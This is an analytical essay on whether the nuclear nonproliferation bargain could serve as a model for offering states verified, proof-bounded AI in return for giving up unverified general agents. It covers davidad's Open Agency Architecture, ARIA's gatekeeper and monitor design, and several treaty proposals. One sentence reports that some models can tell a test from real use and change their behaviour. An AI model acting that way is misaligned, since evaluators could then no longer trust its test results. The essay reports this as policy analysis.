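# Trading safe AI benefits for restraint: the nuclear nonproliferation bargain as a model

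## Background: the nuclear treaty system and two kinds of AI

The nuclear nonproliferation system is the set of treaties, inspections and export rules that governments use to try to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons while still letting them use nuclear energy. Its central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Many people read the NPT as a "grand bargain" in which states without the bomb promise not to acquire one, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the states that have it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose a similar trade. Governments would share AI systems that experts can check for safety, and the states receiving them would give up building general, self-directing systems that nobody can yet check for safety.

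### Why reactors and bombs share materials

Power reactors and nuclear bombs both run on fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits such a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and further neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to drive turbines, while a bomb lets it run away. The materials that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction go by the name of fissile material, and for practical purposes there are two: uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235, and plutonium. (Isotopes are variants of one element that differ in weight.)

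Natural uranium is unsuitable for bombs and most power reactors because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, while more than 99 per cent is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), a guide from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, describes the usual method. A plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at high speed. Uranium-238 is about one per cent heavier, so it drifts towards the outer wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators connect large numbers of them into cascades, in which each passes its richer stream to the next until the gas reaches the level they want.

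Nearly all commercial reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium below 20 per cent counts as low-enriched. Anything above that is highly enriched and goes mainly into naval reactors, weapons and some research reactors. A bomb is technically possible at 20 per cent, but higher enrichment makes for a smaller and lighter weapon. Nuclear-armed countries tend to use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, known as "weapons-grade", according to Down To Earth's *What is uranium enrichment and how is it used for nuclear bombs?*

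A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5 per cent uranium-235, has already done most of the work of making bomb material, which is enriched to 90 per cent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, explains the arithmetic in *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019). Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 atoms of uranium-238 leaves 140 atoms and raises the uranium-235 share to 5 per cent. Removing another 105 leaves 35 atoms and raises it to 20 per cent. Removing 27 more leaves 8 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade. NTI estimates that the first step takes about 70 per cent of the effort, the second 20 per cent and the last 10 per cent.

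Plutonium offers another route to a weapon. It forms in the reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. The operator removes the fuel after 18 to 24 months, when it no longer produces power economically. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025), about 95 per cent of it is still uranium, 1 per cent is plutonium, and 4 per cent is fission products, the highly radioactive fragments of split atoms. These fragments make the mixture hard to handle or turn into a weapon.

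Reprocessing removes the protection. In the standard method, called PUREX, a plant dissolves the spent fuel in nitric acid, draws off uranium and plutonium with organic solvents, and turns each into a powder. The plutonium powder can go into new reactor fuel or, with the right expertise and facilities, into warheads.

Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the two sensitive steps in the civilian fuel cycle. A country that buys its fuel abroad and leaves the spent fuel alone can run reactors without having a ready way to make bomb material, but building either kind of plant, even for purely commercial reasons, gives it one. The US and Russian academies of science started from this point in a joint study published by the National Academies Press, and framed the problem as how nuclear power could expand "without spreading the capability to make nuclear weapons". Engineers call such technology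 dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and dangerous ends.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

The United States exploded the first atomic device in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. By the end of 1953, the American government no longer expected nuclear knowledge to stay secret. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), President Dwight D. Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December that the knowledge several nations then had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others".

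Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The agency would guard the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower hoped this would also begin to shrink the military stockpiles. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could start small, before countries had agreed on a worldwide system of inspection.

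In his speech, Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers to contribute material, but he did not ask the countries receiving it to renounce the bomb. That explicit promise came with the treaty fifteen years later, and it was made to the world at large and in general terms. Later writers nonetheless often describe Atoms for Peace, the American policy that grew out of the speech, as a bargain from the outset. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author write that nations would accept oversight and limits on weapons development in exchange for peaceful technology and expertise.

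Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Since then it has both promoted nuclear power, nuclear medicine and other civilian uses, and checked that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use accounts of nuclear material, cameras, seals and visits by inspectors to detect any diversion.

Civilian nuclear trade meanwhile spread quickly, and so did the physical ability to make bombs. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that this prospect drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership against further spread. Negotiations began in earnest in Geneva in 1965. Governments signed the *Treaty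 on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. According to Robichaud, the treaty has 191 member states, and nine countries have nuclear weapons.

### What the treaty requires

The NPT divides countries into two classes. A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty counts every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. Five articles set out the bargain, and the quotations below come from the text that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

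Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever nuclear weapons", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make them.

Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states make a matching promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons" and not to seek or receive help in making them.

Under Article III, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes "to accept safeguards", which are checks set out in an agreement with the IAEA. They cover nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory or under its control. The article does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. But it bars every party from supplying fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material.

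Article IV contains the civilian half of the trade. It protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they comply with Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and those able to do so are to help others, paying particular attention to developing regions. The wording is broad and does not specify how much aid a supplier owes. The treaty also does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so a state can run both kinds of plant under safeguards and remain within the rules. Governments value that freedom. At a 2007 workshop held by the US and Russian academies in Vienna, participants from a range of countries rejected any idea of signing agreements never to enrich or reprocess.

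Article VI, the disarmament promise, commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It requires parties to negotiate but sets no deadline for a result.

Article X also allows a party to withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Iran's parliament has been considering withdrawal, and a senior security official has said that the country might leave if military action against it resumed. On 23 November 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman told reporters that Iran had not yet decided whether to withdraw, according to *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026), a dispatch from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

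### Models, computing power and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers set the weights by training, which means running examples through the model, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without training it again. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put this file online for anyone to download.

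Training and running large models both take computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the evidence by lawyers, lists compute as one of three drivers of AI's recent progress, along with better algorithms and larger, cleaner datasets.

What a model can do in the world depends on what its developers build around it. A program that estimates the chance of a tumour from a chest scan has one kind of input and one kind of output, and nothing happens until a doctor acts on the estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent, by contrast, as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".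 An agent may create files, take actions on the web or pass work to other agents.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay that takes its title from Eisenhower's speech, gives the example of a user who asks a future AI agent to book an island holiday for the family next month. The agent would look for free dates in the family's calendars, pick possible destinations, apply for visas, book flights and hotels, and write to dog sitters. The user names only the goal, and the system chooses the steps, which would be entirely different for a different request. That breadth makes the system useful, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

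Agents already do more demanding work than booking hotels. In 2025, one placed among the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to the February 2026 announcement of the *International AI Safety Report*, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The announcement added that criminals were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also covers "loss of control", which its contents list under malfunctions, separately from deliberate attacks.

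The proposed AI bargain depends on how much anyone can establish about a system before using it. A verified AI is limited to a defined task and comes with evidence that it stays within a safety specification, an exact description of the behaviour its makers require. The best evidence would be a machine-checked proof, a mathematical argument that a separate program confirms line by line. For an insulin pump, such a proof might show that the dose never exceeds a set limit for any sensor reading the specification covers. An unverified general agent pursues goals across many domains on its own, and no such evidence exists for it. Its developers have to rely on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as the February announcement mentioned.

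The AI counterpart of the promise in Article II would be restraint, a commitment not to build or run unverified general agents. States might accept this commitment in return for verified AI, and then keep it. How well the nuclear record supports this idea depends on how much the nuclear bargain achieved and whether AI has the features that made that bargain workable.

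## The proposal: verified AI offered in return for giving up unverified general agents

The proposal combines a technical idea with a diplomatic one. The technical idea is that engineers could use a very capable AI within limits guaranteed by a mathematical proof. It comes mainly from David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad. The diplomatic idea is to offer states such systems in return for restraint. Several writers on AI policy have proposed this, but they disagree about what states should receive and what they should give up.

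### The Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), davidad asked which AI system could help people end the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. This is the period when a developer might build an AI that escapes human control and the world still has no dependable defence against one.

He proposed splitting the system into parts that people can inspect. One part would learn a model of the world from scientific data, while people separately stated what they wanted and what they feared. A second part would use the model and those statements to make plans, and a third would carry the plans out in real time. An ordinary large model does all of this inside a single network, whose steps are very hard to read. As evidence that the split need not reduce performance, he pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program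 with a similar separation, which he thought could probably still beat the general-purpose model GPT-4 at Go.

The plan depended on four hypotheses:

- Scientists could build a world model accurate enough to guide the system to the end of the risk period, yet clear enough for a group of people to understand.
- People could pick out a set of features of the future such that keeping all of them near zero would make human survival very likely.
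- AI could do the hard searching for a proof without being able to affect whether the proof was right.
- Developers could limit how far ahead the system plans, perhaps to a few decades, so that it would not fix the world's course for good.

He found all four plausible. He also expected people to discover any failure before they switched the system on, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

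Davidad's hypothesis about proofs included a political condition that the method arrive early enough for a coalition able to carry out the plan to be better off switching to it. This is an early form of the bargain, but it has little in common with the sale of a reactor because the stakeholders would jointly govern one system. A "bargaining solver" would calculate how much each stakeholder would gain from each possible plan, then select a compromise in which nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. The stakeholders would review the result and decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to go ahead. Davidad imagined the system building infrastructure on a planetary scale, so the arrangement would be closer to an international monopoly than to trade between suppliers and customers.

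### How a gatekeeper would produce a bounded system

By 2024 Dalrymple was running a programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, begins by arguing that tests can prove a model has a problem but give little confidence when they find none, because users will phrase their requests differently and combine the model with other software in ways that nobody tried.

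Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite family, I, of starting conditions that the system might plausibly meet:

for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here C is one set of starting conditions, P is a probability, and p is a limit that people choose in advance. Covering every set of starting conditions in the family requires a proof.

The tool for producing such guarantees is the "gatekeeper", an AI whose job is to predict the real-world effects of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. One use that Dalrymple suggested is balancing an electricity grid.

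1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, with its power stations, storage, demand and weather. Where nobody knows a probability, the model contains a range of possibilities instead of a single guess. People have to audit the model, because every later step relies on it.
2. They then write a specification in the model's terms. It might put an upper limit on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have come to no harm if it had done nothing.
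3. Developers take a powerful general model and train it into a network that balances the grid well and has a form that suits proof.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that this network, acting in the modelled grid, meets the specification. Nobody has to trust that AI, because it must produce a certificate that a simple, separately verified program can check. When the specification fails, the developers can train the network further on the cases where it failed.
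5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the incoming data with the model. If a safety check fails, a backup controller takes over, with stronger guarantees and usually worse performance.

The result is a controller for one job, with a certificate that a buyer or a foreign government could check for itself. The proof is about a model of the grid, so the certificate is only reliable to the extent that the model matches the real grid.

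### What the 2024 thesis offered other countries

Dalrymple reasoned that a safe system would not help if nobody used it, so it had to be an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. The programme aimed to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field, an AI that performed better and more robustly than existing operations and would be worth billions of pounds if fully adopted. Besides electricity grids, he suggested supply chains, clinical trials and mobile telephone networks. He looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle, whose outcomes did not depend heavily on small differences in starting conditions, and where unreliability was keeping ordinary AI out. An open-ended assistant fits those criteria poorly, so the benefits on offer were mostly better infrastructure and medicine.

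Dalrymple estimated that verified AI would need to provide more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI for states to choose it instead, provided that the whole effort could end the danger in under 15 years. He judged that people at the time expected the effort to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent. He thought a successful programme might change that expectation to 13 years and 6 per cent, and that the effort would actually take 10 years and yield 17 to 20 per cent. These figures, which he used in a simplified model of strategic competition, are assumptions rather than measurements of any working system.

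The thesis contains no treaty and no comparison with Atoms for Peace or the NPT. Dalrymple planned to cooperate through joint workshops, research visits, working groups and arrangements for sharing information, particularly with countries whose nationals need no special British clearance to research sensitive subjects. These countries do not include China. He came closest to a trade in an appendix, where he assumed that the loser of a race to build safe AI would still get at least 99 per cent of what the winner got. He did not describe an institution that would make the winner share.

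Dalrymple proposed making the programme's modelling language and proof checker open source, so that different parties could eventually check certificates for one another's AI systems against international rules. The methods for training an AI to meet a specification would stay in a secure laboratory. He warned that these methods would make misuse substantially easier, because they would work for any specification, and that they must not initially be allowed to spread irreversibly. This arrangement is similar to a country exporting reactors but keeping its enrichment technology at home.

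### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop those training methods, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would more likely than not have turned down every applicant.

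Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis from May 2026, she moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She also gave a political reason for the change that Dalrymple's interview had not mentioned: "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would concentrate instead on "societal resilience", meaning software, hardware and infrastructure that better withstand attacks and failures.

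Its first target is cybersecurity, where verification has already been tested. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew on board. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Such proofs have been hard to extend to larger systems, and Ammann hopes that AI will make them easier to produce. The example supports the claim that people can verify useful software, but it is weaker evidence about AI controllers, whose behaviour comes from training and depends on a physical world that someone must first model.

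ARIA is therefore still developing tools that could be part of a bargain, but it no longer counts on states to agree to one. The tools are open source or freely licensed by default, so a government can use them without promising anything in return.

### Who would give up what

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* is structured as a trade. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement, for instance by controlling exports of AI chips and access to cloud computing.

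O'Keefe presents sharing AI benefits as compensation for the burden of regulation. The compensation might consist of subsidised access to leading models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, support for building domestic expertise, or cash. He says he took "loose inspiration" from the NPT and the IAEA. Members would not have to give up general agents, because a government could allow the use of a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk enough. He leaves the content of the safety standards open, since nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems.

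Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement uses chips more directly as leverage. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

The most demanding version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which every party would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition and accept the same ban, backed by inspection of large groups of chips and limits on training. States would keep today's AI, along with safe systems for particular uses such as self-driving cars. To draw in reluctant governments, Scher and colleagues suggest offering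 security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes.

Article I of the draft limits that access to parties. Some AI work may be acceptable only under international supervision, and only parties may do that work or own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The preamble follows that of the NPT, which promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology to all parties. The NPT, however, lets five states keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament. The MIRI draft has no such class of states, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead.

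Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared his plan to Atoms for Peace in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), but the countries leading in AI would give up much less under it. A coalition of democracies would stay ahead in powerful AI and share the benefits with a growing number of countries that supported it. Scher and colleagues list the essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents".

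| Proposal | What states receive | What states give up | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Civilian nuclear help and a promise of disarmament talks | Nuclear weapons | States without the bomb; the five nuclear-weapon states owe talks and must not spread weapons |
| Dalrymple (2024) | Income from AI with safety guarantees, shared almost equally | Frontier AI outside such guarantees until the danger has passed | Whichever leading players agree; no treaty text |
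| O'Keefe (2024) | Access to models, computing capacity, expertise or cash | Freedom to leave dangerous frontier AI unregulated | Member states, with the United States and its allies at the core |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | States that want to import chips |
| Amodei (2024) | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Rivalry with the leading democracies | States outside the coalition |
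| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Existing AI, safe narrow systems and supervised infrastructure | All work towards superintelligence | Every party, including the United States and China |

None of these proposals contains the whole trade of verified AI for restraint. Dalrymple proposes verified systems but no treaty to distribute them. O'Keefe, Belfield and MIRI set conditions for membership but do not require the AI that members may use to be verified. The MIRI draft would let states keep running current, unverified models because Scher and colleagues regard them as far enough from superintelligence. The trade therefore has to combine Dalrymple's verified systems with the conditions that others adapted from nuclear agreements.

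### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to give advice about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is software that is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly. Governments also lack the agreement about its dangers that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that researchers mostly use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike.

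One such use is to supply concepts. For instance, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. In their version, rival states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure.

After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. If the leader in AI kept its general agents and offered everyone else verified ones, a rival close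 behind would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union did.

The remaining use of the nuclear analogy is to make ambitious ideas seem reasonable. If officials once seriously discussed an international monopoly over nuclear materials, a similar monopoly over AI computing power deserves discussion too. Hatz includes in this category "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues to let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a share in its benefits.

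Her method favours the comparison somewhat, because she included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations. A writer who dismisses the analogy in a paragraph would not be among the 43. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it does not test whether their advice would work. Some of the scholars she covers warn that this history happened only once, which makes it hard to tell which policies mattered.

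Offering verified AI in return for restraint relies more heavily on the nuclear analogy than drawing concepts, warnings or courage from it does. The proposal assumes that an arrangement from one field would work in another, so here the differences between the fields matter.

### The argument in five premises

The proposal is that states ahead in AI should offer verified systems to every state that agrees to give up unverified general agents. The argument for it depends on five premises, each based on a fact from the nuclear case.

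1. *A supplier can hand over the safe benefits without the dangerous capability.* The nuclear fact is that a country can run reactors on imported fuel without an enrichment or reprocessing plant of its own. The AI counterpart would be a certified grid controller that cannot do anything else. Dalrymple's method complicates the picture, because its raw material is a powerful general model. Somebody has to build that model and keep it secure before anyone can make a verified system from it.

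2. *Outsiders can check that a state is keeping its promise.* This borrows from IAEA safeguards, which track physical material. A proof certificate does a different job. It can show a foreign government that a particular AI meets a particular specification, but it cannot show that the state has no other AI running elsewhere. That is why O'Keefe, Belfield and MIRI turn to chips, which are physical objects.

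3. *Suppliers can withhold the benefits from states that refuse.* The nuclear fact is the supply rule in Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of trade. Reactor fuel also runs out, so a customer has to come back for more. A verified AI that arrives as a file does not run out, and the customer can copy it. A supplier could keep the system on its own computers and sell access, but the customer would then depend on the supplier's goodwill. O'Keefe recognises the difficulty. He wants sharing that strengthens the countries receiving it, yet he worries that one of them might leave the agreement and take the computing power and model weights with it.

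4. *Both sides gain more by keeping the deal than by breaking it.* In the nuclear case, Washington and Moscow shared an interest in having fewer nuclear powers, while other states could get civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours would hold back too. For AI, Dalrymple's threshold of 5 per cent is a guess at how large the safe benefits must be. The premise is hardest to defend for a state that believes it is about to win the race, since restraint would cost it the most.

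5. *Other states would catch a breach in time to act.* The nuclear counterpart is the work that still separates a civilian programme from a weapon, which inspectors may notice while there is time to respond. The margin can be small, since most of the enrichment effort has already gone into ordinary reactor fuel. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry about AI, where a country that already has the chips might move quickly. They also set a much stricter standard for success. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, North Korea did so after leaving it, and the treaty survived all four. In their view, a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war.

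## Whether civilian nuclear help bought restraint

The nuclear bargain is a good model for AI only if civilian nuclear help was one of the reasons governments gave up the bomb. If they gave it up for other reasons, the NPT may still be a successful treaty, but it is poor evidence that states will renounce a dangerous technology in return for a safe one.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, the political scientists Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that civilian nuclear help contributed to restraint. They call the trade of civilian technology for restraint "a fundamental bargain" and use it to support a formal model of technology sharing between AI rivals. They note that about 40 countries are able to make nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. They accept that "nuclear umbrellas", the promises of nuclear-armed states to defend their allies, also held countries back, but write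 that civilian help "appears to have been an important factor" in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons. Their caution is justified, because we would expect few nuclear states under almost any explanation of restraint.

### What the treaty exchanged

People who call the NPT a bargain disagree on its terms. Stafford and Trager describe it as an exchange of technology for restraint. An account of the 2026 Review Conference in InDepthNews (2026) describes the "core grand bargain" as restraint in exchange for disarmament by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, without mentioning technology. Alexis Cudey's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), published by the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, includes both technology and disarmament.

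Article IV does not look much like something given in exchange for restraint, though its open-ended promise of help comes closest. Cudey calls the article's right to nuclear energy "a granted right", but the treaty calls it inalienable, which implies that states already had it. The right also belongs to all parties, including the five that kept their weapons. Governments still use this language: the agenda for the 2026 conference, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), included a review by one of the main committees of "the inalienable right of all parties to the Treaty" to develop and use nuclear energy.

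Many states also received nuclear help before anyone asked them to promise not to build weapons. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the United States used the Atoms for Peace programme to share civilian facilities and extend its influence. Nuclear trade in those years sped up construction of enrichment and reprocessing plants that could produce bomb fuel. From the 1950s onwards, a dozen states seriously considered or pursued weapons, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the earliest.

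The treaty did not close this gap at once. Robichaud compares the NPT in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa at first declined to join. The supply rule in Article III bound only the parties, so a supplier outside the treaty could sell on its own terms.

Exporting countries tightened controls on nuclear exports after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. That year they drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also began meeting as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Governments then wrote these guidelines into their own laws. By 1975 membership in the Nonproliferation Treaty had grown from 46 states to 91.

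The dates cannot show whether the stricter rules increased membership. The rules gave states outside the treaty more to lose, but India's test also gave governments a new reason to worry about their neighbours. The dates do show that the treaty text alone did not make civilian help conditional. Suppliers also had to agree on common rules, and they did so only after the test alarmed them. Suppliers of verified AI would have to reach a similar agreement, and would presumably want to do so before an alarming event.

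### How far the forecasts were wrong

People who argue that the treaty succeeded usually compare the number of nuclear states that experts expected with the number that exist. President Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear-capable states came from a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara listed eight countries that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

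McNamara's list was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Half of the countries on it went nuclear at some point. China and Israel had the bomb before 1973, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. The other four, Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden, never built a bomb. McNamara's bigger mistake was expecting many more countries to follow as the cost of a bomb fell by a factor of two to five.

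The Central Intelligence Agency made a similar mistake after India's test, when it listed ten more nations with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired them since.

Some of the difference between forecast and outcome may come from errors in the forecasts. Moeed Yusuf's survey, which Robichaud cites, found that an overwhelming majority of studies from 1949 to 1964 treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable and tended to assume that the obstacles were technical. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it was able to, but he was generalising from the only three countries that had one at the time. If analysts overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, there was less proliferation for the treaty to prevent than the forecasts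 suggest.

### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

It is hard to test the bargain by comparing countries that joined the treaty, or received civilian help, with countries that did not, because governments chose which group to be in for reasons connected with whether they wanted a bomb. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 10 out of 100 countries will build the bomb whatever happens, and the other 90 have no interest in it. The uninterested countries give up nothing they want by joining a treaty against the bomb, so 85 of them sign, along with 2 of the determined ones. Of the 87 members, 2 build a bomb, or about 2 per cent. Of the 13 countries outside, 8 build one, or about 62 per cent. The treaty seems to work extremely well, although the example assumes that it changes nobody's behaviour.

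Civilian help can also look dangerous among the same 100 countries, even when it again has no effect. Suppose that 8 of the 10 determined countries ask for reactors, because reactors bring training and materials, while only 30 of the other 90 do. Then 8 of the 38 countries that receive help build a bomb (about 21 per cent), compared with 2 of the 62 that receive none (about 3 per cent).

This kind of sorting did occur. According to Robichaud, some of the states that initially stayed out of the treaty already had active weapons programmes. Of the six non-nuclear-weapon states he names, Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs afterwards, and Argentina and Brazil never did. Suppliers also chose whom to help. If the United States used reactors to win influence, it had reason to favour friendly governments,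 many of which already had American protection.

Help has also become so common that few countries without it remain for comparison. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of states that submits joint papers to NPT meetings, counted 146 IAEA member states, 35 of them among the least developed countries, that had taken part in the agency's technical cooperation. This is good evidence that governments value the help, but weak evidence that they gave anything up to get it, since the agency that runs the programme is eleven years older than the treaty.

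Selection effects apply equally to the argument that the help did harm. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the worry that civilian assistance encouraged the spread of weapons technology. They cite a 2012 book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, subtitled *How "Atoms for Peace" Programs Cause Nuclear Insecurity*. The mechanism is plausible, since countries that learn to run civilian plants acquire skills that a weapons programme also needs. But to show that the help caused a weapons programme, a researcher has to separate the countries that became interested in the bomb after receiving help from those that asked for help because they were already interested.

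If civilian nuclear help only appeared to buy restraint, an offer of verified AI might achieve little. If that help actually spread the means of making weapons, a badly designed AI offer could make matters worse by giving states staff, computing power and experience that they could use to build unverified agents.

### Other reasons not to build a bomb

Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to security guarantees, export controls, pressure and a shared norm. He does not list civilian nuclear help, although it could have worked alongside some of these factors.

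The guarantees were openly offered in exchange for restraint. After 1974 the United States reaffirmed its protection for allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Robichaud cites archival research by the historian Jonathan Hunt suggesting that such bargains within alliances existed alongside the grand bargain and restrained regional powers. They would account for the restraint of Germany, Japan and Australia on McNamara's list, but less well for that of Sweden, which belonged to no alliance.

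If security guarantees were decisive, the nuclear case still shows that states will give up a weapon, but they did so in exchange for protection against attack. An AI treaty that offered only medical software and better electricity grids would not provide that protection. A government that feared a rival's AI might reasonably ask how the treaty would make it safer.

Export controls, unlike civilian help, worked by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Sanctions and force made pursuing one still less attractive. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud concedes that sanctions have a mixed record in the hard cases but thinks the prospect of them deterred other states. This is difficult to check because a government that quietly drops the idea of building a bomb leaves little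 evidence that it considered one. Civilian trade may have made the threat of sanctions more effective, since suppliers could cut off fuel to a country that relied on imports.

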